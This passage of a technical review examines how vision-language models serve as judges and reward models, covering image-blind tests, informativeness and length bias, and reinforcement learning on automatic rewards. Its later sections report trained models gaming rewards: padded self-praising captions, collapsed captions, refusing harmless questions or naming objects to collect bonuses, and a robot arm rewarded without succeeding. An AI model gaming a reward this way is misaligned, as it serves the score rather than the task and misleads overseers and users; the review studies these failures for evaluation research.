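| R1-Reward | 71.9% | 85.7% | 82.2% | 99.6% |
| BaseReward | 82.2% | 92.2% | 72.8% | 81.5% |

BaseReward leads R1-Reward by ten points on one benchmark but trails it by nine on the other, mainly because its training data included no coding. Its 92.2% on hallucination pairs may partly reflect familiarity with the data, because VL-RewardBench took those pairs from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, and BaseReward trained on the last two. A text-only model can score almost as well as one with images on familiar data of this kind, so a blind test would be especially useful here.

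Newer benchmarks compare more than two written answers at a time. *You Only Judge Once* introduces 240 questions about images, each with eight answers that people ranked. The answers come from models including GPT-5 and the much older LLaVA-7B, so a scorer might do well by recognizing a strong model's style.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks, three that involve generating or editing images and one that involves reasoning with them. Each task has 1,000 expert-judged pairs. The researchers used several models to filter the pairs and kept those on which human experts strongly agreed. Gemini 3 Pro was right 75% to 80% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 59% for GPT-4o and over 90% for people. The abstract doesn't mention a blind baseline, in which the judge can't see the images. Such a baseline would mean little for the generation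 and editing tasks, because the pictures are part of the answers and a judge without them would have almost nothing to compare.

### When text-only data helps

Training on text alone isn't always harmful. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets, some of which had no images. Several of the models trained without images did surprisingly well on questions with images.

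| Training data | Images in training | Multimodal RewardBench | Its short visual questions | Hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMPR | yes | 69.8% | 84.0% | 95.5% |
| RLAIF-V | yes | 65.3% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| R1-Reward's data | yes | 67.9% | 84.1% | 78.4% |
| Olmo-2 | no | 71.4% | 85.6% | 57.6% |
| Tulu-3 | no | 70.1% | 83.0% | 60.4% |
| Ultra-Hard | no | 68.5% | 85.8% | 62.6% |

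The paper attributes the good results to the many math and safety examples in the text-only data. Checking a calculation takes much the same skill whether or not the question includes a picture. The reward models also started from a VLM that could already interpret images, and training on text apparently didn't destroy that ability. This would explain why they did so well on short visual questions, such as how many objects are in a photograph.

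It may also be that many pairs in Multimodal RewardBench don't require the image. Testing the same reward models with the images removed would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include such a test. On hallucination pairs, where the image should matter most, the models trained only on text scored at least 15 points lower than the others.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained BaseReward itself on both kinds of data, 2.8 million pairs in total. They then used it to train a small VLM by reinforcement learning and compared it with a rule that gives one point for an exact match with the known answer and zero otherwise. BaseReward raised the VLM's win rate on a conversation test from 48.4% to 54.0%, while the rule lowered it to 46.4%. The rule did better on a hallucination benchmark, raising the score from 43.1 to 46.3, compared with 45.4 for BaseReward. Using the rule where an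 answer matched exactly and BaseReward otherwise gave the best hallucination score, 47.5.

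## Tests of whether judges use the image

The reward models in the previous section learned from their training pairs which wording tends to be preferred. A VLM judge may have had no such training, but its prompt usually lists accuracy, helpfulness and detail as criteria, and it can assess the last two from the text alone. Three studies from 2026 tested how much such judges rely on the image. One removed it, one replaced it, and one changed the events it showed.

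### Six judges without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had VLM judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, with and without the image. They define

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it,

where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. They used VL-RewardBench and MLLM-as-a-Judge, a 2024 benchmark with 7,756 pairs of answers on subjects from captions to math and charts.

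| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |

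The paper calls the judges "nearly blind to images". Without the image, no judge's score fell by more than 2.9 points on the first benchmark or 4.0 on the second, and two judges scored slightly higher on the first.

The image reliance score compares accuracies, though, not individual verdicts. Suppose a judge is right on 65 of 100 pairs without the images and on 66 with them. The images may have changed one verdict, or they may have corrected 15 and spoiled 14. The score is one point in both cases, even though 29 verdicts depended on the images in the second.

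### Informativeness bias

In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the name of a park. Answer A correctly says that the picture doesn't show the name. Answer B gives one and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. People preferred A, but the judge picked B.

Zou and colleagues call this informativeness bias, a judge's tendency to prefer the more detailed answer even when the image contradicts it. To measure it, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer, going by helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, with instructions to ignore correctness. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs and the less informative one in 32%. The bias is

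accuracy when the more informative answer is better − accuracy when the less informative answer is better.

The last column below, calculated from the other numbers, gives the share of all pairs in which the judge picks the more informative answer.

| Judge | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | Bias (points) | Picks the more informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
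| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 | 76% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 | 74% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 | 66% |

The paper highlights drops of 40.6 to 59.0 points. Two judges, Phi-4-multimodal (29.5) and LLaVA-1.6-34B (60.2), fall outside that range. Every judge in the table scores below chance when the less informative answer is better.

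A program that always picked the more informative answer would be right 68% of the time on this benchmark, at least as often as any of the eight judges in the study. When Zou and colleagues removed pairs until the two groups were the same size, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. This figure is the average of the two middle columns (55.8% for GPT-4o), so it isn't independent evidence, but it shows how much a judge's published accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in the benchmark.

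Phi-4-multimodal picks the more informative answer slightly less often than people do, but still has a bias of 29.5 points because it often picks that answer in the wrong pairs. The measure therefore combines a preference for detail with ordinary mistakes.

The same data contain evidence that the image has an effect. For every judge and on both benchmarks, the image helped more when the less informative answer was better. The paper also reports that informativeness bias is up to 18.6 points higher without the image. This is the same finding, because the bias increase equals the image's benefit in those cases minus its benefit in the others. If a judge has an image reliance score of 2 on MLLM-as-a-Judge and a difference of 18.6 points, the image must raise its accuracy by about 15 points where the less informative answer is better and lower it by about 4 points elsewhere. The two effects nearly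 cancel out because the second group is twice as large.

### Detail and length

More informative answers tend to be longer, so the judges might just prefer longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when the longer answer is better minus accuracy when the shorter one is. Length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, about 26 and 31 points below their informativeness bias.

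To control for length, they also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: bias before | After | VL-RewardBench: bias before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
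| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Between 61% and 83% of the bias remained, so length can't be the main explanation. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the stretched answer is usually the less informative one, and a judge may reject it for the repetition that stretching adds. Pairs that had equal lengths from the start would avoid this problem.

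### How far to trust the labels

The analysis depends on GPT-4o's choice of the more informative answer in each pair. Zou and colleagues had people make the same choice for 100 pairs from each benchmark, and the people agreed with GPT-4o on 91% and 94% of them. If the labels they disagreed with are random errors, those errors mix up the two groups and make the bias look smaller than it is.

Systematic errors would be a bigger problem. GPT-4o is also one of the judges, and it is likely to favor answers that it labeled as helpful and relevant. This could exaggerate GPT-4o's bias. This effect is a weaker explanation for Llama and LLaVA, unless their preferences resemble GPT-4o's.

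A model that picks the more helpful and relevant answer without the image is also close to being a blind judge. As with the text-only model that Li, Wen and colleagues used to sort their pairs, mistakes in the human labels create a gap in measured accuracy between the two groups, even for a judge that makes no errors. If 10% of those labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would have a measured bias of 19 points. It would appear to be right on 96% of pairs in the larger group and 77% in the smaller one, where the wrong labels make up a larger share.

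Zou and colleagues found many wrong labels in these benchmarks and corrected them by hand before their tests. In one case, annotators had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags to one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly showed far more than 27. Evidently, people can have informativeness bias too. But a perfect judge would show a gap of 59 points only if about 24% of the labels were still wrong.

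The paper also argues that judges often pick the wrong answer even though they can read the image correctly. When asked the park question directly, the judge correctly answered that no sign gave the name. The paper gives examples of this failure but doesn't count how often it happens, and a related experiment suggests that it explains only part of the problem. In that experiment, GPT-4o first answered each question itself, then used its answer as a reference for judging. When the less informative answer was better, its accuracy rose only from 26.3% to 31.8%. If GPT-4o usually had the right answer and just failed to apply it, this should have helped more. The paper's proposed remedy, BIRCH, worked better by having the judge correct both answers against the image instead.

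### What a blind test can prove

A judge may lose little accuracy without the image because the benchmark's questions can be answered from text. In that case, the small loss doesn't show whether the judge uses the image when it has one. On POVID, almost every answer could be determined from the text, so even a perfect judge would have gained almost nothing from the images.

This objection is weaker for MLLM-as-a-Judge. No judge in the blind test was right on more than 65.5% of the pairs, so the text alone can't have been enough for these judges. Each judge could have improved on over a third of the pairs when given the image, but the largest net gain was 2.9 points.

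The remaining pairs still have several possible explanations. Some labels may reflect the annotators' taste, which the image couldn't help anyone predict. The judge may ignore the image, or it may use the image but misread it, which would correct some verdicts and spoil others. A blind test gives much the same result in all three cases.

A better design keeps the text the same and changes the image so that the correct verdict reverses. For example, one photograph shows two horses beside a red fence, and another shows two horses beside a blue fence. For each photograph, the judge chooses between the captions "Two horses stand beside a red fence" and "Two horses stand beside a blue fence".

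| Judge | Accuracy | Both photographs right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the image and always picks "red" | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the image correctly | 100% | 100% |

The wording alone cannot raise accuracy above 50%, so any higher score must come from using the image. Informativeness bias can be tested the same way, without GPT-4o's labels. The judge would choose between a plain caption and one that adds a farmer, once for a photograph with a farmer and once for a photograph without one. A judge that always prefers more detail would get one of the two right.

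A judge may do poorly on this test because it ignores the image or because it misreads it. Giving the judge a written description of the image's contents would help to distinguish the two. If its verdicts improve, the judge can apply the facts but has trouble getting them from the image.

### Black and swapped images

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) came closer to this design. Judges graded a single answer from 1 to 10, then graded it again after the researchers changed part of the input. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, based on 29 older datasets, and covers nine kinds of change. The black-image test replaces the picture with a black one in 205 samples, and the image-swap test replaces it with an unrelated picture in 202 others.

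Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote questions that were supposed to require the picture, and 12 annotators rejected those that could be answered without it. Three other VLMs wrote the answers. For each change that should lower the grade, sensitivity is the average of

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1),

where y is the original grade and ŷ is the grade after the change. The average leaves out answers that already had the lowest grade.

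A grade that falls from 9 to 8 loses one of the eight points it could lose, which gives a value of 1/8 = 0.125. A fall from 9 to 1 gives 1, and a rise from 9 to 10 gives 0. Because rises count as zero instead of negative, random variation alone produces a small positive average. A judge that changes a 9 to an 8 or a 10 with equal probability averages about 0.06.

The study covers 26 models, and the table shows a selection. Some were tested both with and without "thinking", which means writing out their reasoning before the grade. For the last column, the researchers replaced the question and kept the picture.

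| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.989 |
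| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.992 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

For answers that originally got a 9, the average grade with the black image would be 1.7 from a judge with a sensitivity of 0.912, 3.6 from Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, and 7.5 from GPT-5.1. Failing to use the image is therefore common among judges but not universal, and the best judges hardly have this problem.

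The last column shows that the weaker judges can penalize a mismatch. GPT-5.1 gave the lowest possible grade whenever the answer didn't fit the question, but it rarely penalized an answer that didn't fit the picture.

Larger size and specialized training don't reliably make judges more sensitive to the image. LLaVA-Critic was trained to evaluate answers, and its 72-billion-parameter version was less sensitive than the 7-billion one in both image tests. Thinking usually made judges more reliable overall, but GPT-5.1 and o3 did poorly even with thinking set to high effort.

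### Possible excuses for a high grade

A judge might treat a black picture as a technical fault and grade the rest of the sample. To check this, Lee and colleagues let three judges answer "N/A" when they couldn't evaluate an answer. GPT-5 mini did so for 87% of the samples in which both the question and the picture were missing, but it rarely did so when only the picture was wrong: 9% of the time with a black picture and 4% with an unrelated one. Its sensitivity on the samples it still graded was hardly higher than before, at 0.123 and 0.214.

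In one of the published examples, the question asks for a sum of figures that appear only in a charity's financial report, but the report has been swapped for a picture of elephants. The judge wrote that the picture was unrelated but that this didn't affect the task, and it praised the answer's arithmetic. It processed the picture well enough to describe the mismatch, but the mismatch didn't affect the grade.

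Some questions depend on the picture less than intended. One asks whether the front of a logistics building is more likely brick or smooth metal paneling, and the answer includes the fact that large warehouses typically use metal. A person might give this answer a decent grade without seeing the photograph. But all the judges graded the same samples, so such questions can't explain the difference between Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1.

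The prompt explains part of the failure. A prompt that made GPT-5 mini inspect the question, the image and the answer separately raised its sensitivity to black images from 0.111 to 0.372 and to unrelated images from 0.183 to 0.399. It also lowered its sensitivity to unrelated questions from 0.995 to 0.852.

A judge can get a high value just by recognizing that elephants have nothing to do with a financial report. A large drop after an image swap therefore shows that the image affects the grade, but not that the judge would detect a small error, such as one invented farmer. CLIPScore also depended on having the right image and still missed small errors, and Gemini-3.1-Pro, a successor to the best judge in this table, missed most of the real errors in DetailVerifyBench.

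### Success and failure in a grid world

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on images from a simulator. Its benchmark, GridWM-Judge, is based on MiniGrid, a simple game in which a character moves across a grid, picks up keys, opens doors and tries to reach a goal. The judge receives frames from one run of the game and decides whether the character succeeded. The simulator records the outcome, so the correct verdict is certain and the test needs no human labels.

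Each successful run is paired with a failed one. To create the failure, the researchers change something at the start, such as the position of the goal, and replay exactly the same moves. The text is the same for both runs, so the difference is visible only in the frames. A judge that ignores the frames and always gives the same verdict gets no pair completely right, and one that guesses at random gets at most 25% of pairs right on average.

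They also showed the same runs in two formats, with the frames either combined into one picture or sent as separate images. The format shouldn't change the verdict. In the first test, with 18 successful runs, GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed perfectly across the two formats, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs, which is one of 18. A judge that rejects nearly everything will be consistent whether or not it can follow the game. (The perfect agreement is itself uncertain, because another table in the paper, which pools successes and failures, puts it at 0.66.)

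The researchers later repeated the test with many more runs. This time, the judge also received an example of a successful run and had to work out the goal from it.

| Judge | Accepts the success | Rejects the matched failure | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *442 pairs, no example* | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.3% | 99.3% | 4.3% |
| *432 pairs, with an example* | | | |
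| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4's 6% was therefore not typical, but its share of completely correct pairs is still only slightly above the 25% that guessing could reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected almost everything. Qwen3-32B accepted all 432 successes and all 432 failures, so it would have scored perfectly on a test with only successful runs.

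The Qwen result may have occurred because the model received no usable images. In a separate test, the judges described single frames from the game, and Qwen3-32B scored zero for both the character's position and the visible objects across all 144 frames.

The prompt also affects how readily a judge accepts a run. On one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 26% of the successful runs when asked for a direct verdict and 69% when asked for a structured one. The share of pairs it got completely right rose from 22% to 54%, so it must have been getting more information from the frames than its direct verdicts suggested. Asking GPT-5.4 for reasons as well cut acceptance from 83% to 45% but hardly changed the share of pairs it got completely right.

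### Seeing and judging

For 98 pairs, Zhang and colleagues also gave the judges a written list of facts about each run, instead of the frames or along with them. The list left out the goal and the outcome. The table shows how often a judge got both runs of a pair right.

| Judge | Frames | Written facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.9% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 92.9% | 99.0% |

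When given the facts in writing, Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no mistakes. Most of its errors with the frames must therefore come from misreading them or failing to infer the goal. It identified the goal correctly in 40% of cases from the frames and 91% from the written facts. GPT-5.4 also improved a lot, but it still failed on almost a quarter of the pairs, so not all of its errors come from reading the frames. Its gain is less certain than Gemini's because it varied a lot between versions of the game.

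This weakens the claim that judges ignore images, at least for these two models. Zou and colleagues' blind test can't distinguish a judge that misreads the picture from one that reads it correctly but rewards the longer description. The first needs better vision, and the second needs different instructions or training.

A judge that does badly on MiniGrid might still notice a farmer in a photograph. MiniGrid's grid worlds consist of flat colored squares with a few simple symbols, and VLMs were probably trained on far fewer such pictures than photographs. The judge also has to follow a sequence of events, which a caption metric doesn't. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how judges would perform on real robots.

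The researchers ran a smaller test with 100 pairs in computer-generated 3D houses. Without an example run, GPT-5.4 got 23% of the pairs completely right and Gemini 3 Flash got 47%. With one, they got 16% and 20%, no better than guessing. The difficulty therefore extends beyond flat symbols, though these scenes are still simulated.

### Planted errors and more recent judges

*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tests judges on answers meant to help people who are blind or have low vision. The questions are about short videos of streets, rooms and hands handling objects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted errors into correct answers, for example by changing "closes" to "opens again", and left the rest unchanged.

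The judges then chose between the correct answer and the altered one, in both orders. GPT-5.4 picked the correct answer both times in 65.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.2%, and five smaller open models in 22.7% to 34.9%, where guessing would give 25%. The answer pairs closely resemble minimal-error pairs, but they don't test only whether judges use the video, because some planted errors make the answer contradict itself and a judge can find them from the text.

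Identifying the type of error was harder. With two guesses among 12 types, GPT-5.4 named the right one 52.6% of the time. It had particular trouble with answers that left out important evidence from the video, an omission that a judge can detect only by comparing the answer with the video.

The two larger judges had almost no length bias. When one answer was just a wordier version of the other, GPT-5.4 chose the wordier one in both orders in only 2.9% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.1%, compared with 80.3% for the open model MiniCPM-V4.5-8B. The wordier answers added no details, though, so these judges could still have informativeness bias.

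In another test, GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the correct reference answer in 94.2% of cases, whichever came first. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a preference for its own output. Informativeness bias would produce the same result if GPT-5.4's answers contain more detail than the references. Some of its answers may also be better than the references.

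## What happens when models are trained on visual rewards

The judges in the previous section scored fixed sets of answers. CIDEr also looked acceptable in such tests, and its tolerance of captions ending in "with a" became obvious only when models were trained on it. Several groups have now trained VLMs on automatic scores and checked the results by other means.

### Captions that shrink and captions that praise themselves

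*CapRL* (Xing, Dong et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, to write detailed captions. In one run, the reward came from UnifiedReward 2.0, a multimodal reward model for both written answers and generated images. In another, it came from an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B acting as a judge. Both scorers received the image, the caption and instructions to rate the caption from 1 to 5, considering its coverage, detail and accuracy.

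With UnifiedReward, the captions kept getting shorter until the model wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues blame the reward model's training data, which included many captions from datasets for training image generators. Such captions are usually short and name only the main objects. With the Qwen judge, the captions instead grew longer and filled up with text that had little to do with the image.

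In one example, the model captions a bar chart of a survey on how Republicans see Donald Trump. It ends with two paragraphs praising its own caption as "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". It also misreads the chart, reporting 51% for ages 50 to 64 where the chart shows 92%.

The training method can turn a judge's slight preference into a large change. Both runs used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of captions for each image and the training compares each caption's reward with the rest of the group:

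advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If a judge rates four captions 4, 4, 4 and 5, the last one has an advantage of 1.73, the same as if the ratings were 1, 1, 1 and 5. A judge that rates nearly every caption as good, but padded ones slightly higher, therefore pushes the model towards padding as hard as if it had rated the other captions as terrible.

Xing and colleagues compared the trained models by having a text-only language model answer questions from 11 benchmarks using only the models' captions. The last two rows show results for the model trained on Xing and colleagues' own reward, which the next part explains, and for a VLM 24 times as large.

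| Captions from | Average of 11 benchmarks | ChartQA (charts) | MMStar (general images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 39.9 | 65.6 | 46.4 |
| Trained on UnifiedReward | 38.4 | 54.9 | 45.4 |
| Trained on the Qwen judge | 42.5 | 71.4 | 47.7 |
| Trained on CapRL's reward | 48.3 | 80.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no such training | 48.3 | 80.2 | 55.0 |

The second row presumably comes from earlier in the UnifiedReward run, since ":description" doesn't contain the answers to half the questions about charts.

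Training on the Qwen judge made the captions more useful overall, even though the model padded them, so the results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that rewards from VLM judges are "fundamentally unreliable". *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to video and got a similar result. Training on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the average from 41.2 to 44.7, compared with 47.5 for the paper's own reward. Neither paper tested a larger judge, and a judge no bigger than the model it trains may be especially easy to exploit.

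### A reward based on questions

CapRL's own reward measures how useful a caption is to someone who can't see the image. A language model receives the caption and N multiple-choice questions about the image, and

reward = number of correct answers / N.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes the questions, five for each image. A smaller VLM then tries each question several times with the image and several times without it. Xing and colleagues keep the questions that it usually gets right with the image and wrong without it. This blind test removes questions that the language model could answer from general knowledge, and it left about 75,000 images. Captions scored 1.1 points lower on average when the model was trained on questions that had failed the test.

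CapRL's lead in the table is partly built in, because its reward and the evaluation both have a small Qwen language model answer questions from the caption. In a more independent experiment, the researchers trained new VLMs on different captions of the same images, then tested them on questions with access to the images. The VLMs trained on CapRL's captions averaged 59.9 over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.1 for those trained on the captions that came with the images. This is good evidence that CapRL's captions are useful, but it doesn't show how much worse a judge's reward would have been, because nobody trained a VLM on captions from the runs that used a judge.

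### What the questions leave out

Suppose there are two questions about the horse photograph: what color the fence is, and what one of the horses is resting its head on. The caption with the red fence and the invented farmer gets half of the reward, and it would get the same without the farmer. Inventing the farmer lowers the reward only if one of the questions is about people.

The reward also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. If the captioning model can't make out what the horse is resting its head on, it can leave the detail out, and the language model then has no basis for an answer. The prompt's examples include the option "Can not answer based on the caption", which scores zero. A wrong guess also scores zero, but a lucky one scores a point. CIDEr, by contrast, lowers the score a little for a noun that isn't in the references.

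Yang and colleagues tested for this indirectly. On HAT, the set of captions with expert-marked errors, training on the question reward raised the coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7 and the factuality score slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5. The results for videos are less reassuring. As with SPICE, recall and precision compare the caption with a reference.

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
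|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

If supported statements grew in line with recall, unsupported statements about objects roughly tripled. Yang and colleagues point out that a long caption can mention true details that the reference lacks, though they acknowledge occasional hallucinations. Gaps in the references probably aren't the whole explanation, because precision still fell by seven points on Dream-1K, where the researchers used denser references and accepted plausible details that the original ones lacked.

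The question reward also encourages longer captions, because they can answer more questions. When the reward had no length limit, over 30% of the captions in training exceeded the maximum length. CapRL++ therefore adds a bonus that a caption keeps in full up to 2,048 tokens and loses completely above 3,072. These limits still allow far longer captions than most images need. One caption that the CapRL paper presents as a success describes the same British flag under three separate headings.

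A description can also be useful while drawing on the wrong input. In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) studied models that answer questions about a sound recording while also receiving an image. They swapped images and recordings between samples to measure how much of the total effect on the answer came from the image. The image's share should have been zero, but it was about 48%. One of their rewards, like CapRL's, depends on how much the model's description of the input helps a second model answer the question. Training on it left the image's share practically unchanged. Training with a judge that graded the descriptions raised the share by two percentage points. This judge gave credit for describing the image about three times as often as for describing the sound. These effects are small, but neither reward achieved its purpose of making the model use the right input.

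### Three rules for a safety task

Yao and colleagues mostly tested rule-based rewards rather than learned judges. In their main task, a VLM receives an image and a question, and must answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first to imitate good answers and then with GRPO on one of three rewards.

The first reward, "outcome-only", checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". It receives neither the image nor a reference answer.

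| Question | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

With these numbers, refusing scores higher on average whenever the model estimates more than a one-in-three chance that a question is risky. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% are risky, so refusing everything earns more than answering everything. Any response to a harmless question gets the full 1.5 points if it contains no refusal phrase, whatever else it says. Each word subtracts 0.01 points, so a short, empty reply scores higher than a long, helpful one.

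The second reward, "answer-aware", makes these points smaller and gives up to 3 more for using words from a reference answer. The formula is 3 × √(share of the reference's words in the response), so a response with a quarter of the words gets half of the 3 points. The third, "evidence-aware", adds a bonus for mentioning things from a list that another VLM made in advance of what the image shows. It subtracts points for words in neither the list nor the reference.

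A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, then classified responses as hacks or not, using the image, question, risk label and reference answer. The table shows the share of responses labeled as hacks on the test set, excluding ambiguous questions.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
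| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The highest rate with these three rewards was 48.1%, for the smallest model with the outcome-only reward and ambiguous questions included. Part of this comes from a mismatch between the reward and the judge's reference answers. The reward gives extra points for refusing ambiguous questions, while the reference answers them and adds a safety note, so the judge counts such refusals as hacks. But the rate also rose with the answer-aware reward, from 25.5% to 30.6%, although that reward gives more points for answering ambiguous questions than for refusing them.

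Larger models hacked the reward less, but they still did it. After reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's responses got lower grades from the judge than before on 54.9% of questions. With the answer-aware reward, the average grade rose slightly, but 26.4% of responses got worse.

The researchers also gave the models an extreme reward, with five points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and at most one for anything else. In this test, the hacking rate depended on the training algorithm. It was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% or 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. RLOO also reached high reward fastest.

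### Newly rewarded failures

A high hacking rate doesn't prove that training caused the hacks, since the model may have given similar responses before training. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate a newly rewarded failure rate, the share of hacks among responses that earn more reward than the model's earlier response to the same question.

For example, suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, and the reward rose for 50 responses, including 25 of the hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate is then 50%, compared with 40% overall, so hacks are more common where the reward rose. The paper reports this pattern for the 2-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models, with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

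The paper says this confirms that reinforcement learning creates new failures, but the measure can't quite show that because it doesn't check whether the earlier response was also a hack. If the model went from a long unnecessary refusal to a short one, the reward would rise and the response would count as a newly rewarded failure, although the model had failed both times. The direct comparisons of responses from before and after training are stronger evidence that training made the responses worse.

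In a second task, the models answered questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the format of the response, it rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting value. The reward was clearly a poor measure of performance on the task, which is unsurprising because it didn't depend on whether the answers were correct.

### Checking for objects by keyword

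The evidence-aware reward led to more hacking than the answer-aware one at all four model sizes, even though it has more information about the image. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can collect the bonus by naming objects without using them in its answer. Their prompt for another judge includes this example: "I cannot assist. The image contains knives."

Each difference is small. With 320 test questions, the smallest model's 2.2-point difference is seven responses, so the agreement across four model sizes is more convincing than any single comparison. The judge's definition of a hack lists unnecessary refusals, generic or irrelevant answers and overly safe ones, but not details that the image contradicts, so the evidence-aware reward may have reduced invented objects without affecting the hacking rate.

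The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a VLM rather than a keyword list checked the evidence. But the task changed along with the checking method, because the keyword check ran on the safety questions and the VLM check on the charts. The paper presents the test as changing only the checking method. Qwen3-VL-235B also both gave the VLM reward and identified the hacks afterwards, so the trained model may have learned to use the image better, or it may have learned what this judge accepts. A fair comparison would run both checks on the same task and have people or a different judge assess the results.

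### High reward without success on a robot task

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on Assemble-Nut, a task that requires picking up a nut and putting it in the right place. A VLM gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure based on the video. The simulator recorded whether the arm had really succeeded, so they could check the VLM's rewards without relying on another judge.

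The VLM's reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

At the start of training, a robot arm that can't yet do the task produces only failures, so every reward it gets is a mistake by the judge. If the judge accepts one in ten of the attempts that lift the nut and rejects every attempt that doesn't, the arm learns to lift the nut but gets no extra reward for going further. A judge that misses some real successes only slows learning, yet overall accuracy counts both kinds of error the same.

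Gumbsch and colleagues therefore adjust the judge's instructions before training, using a few demonstrations of the task. Another VLM proposes new wording, and they keep whichever version scores highest on

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

This improved training on several tasks, but under the formula a judge that rejects everything already scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovered once it reached a prompt that produced such a judge, so the method repeats the search from different starting points.

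### Earning the reward without learning to look

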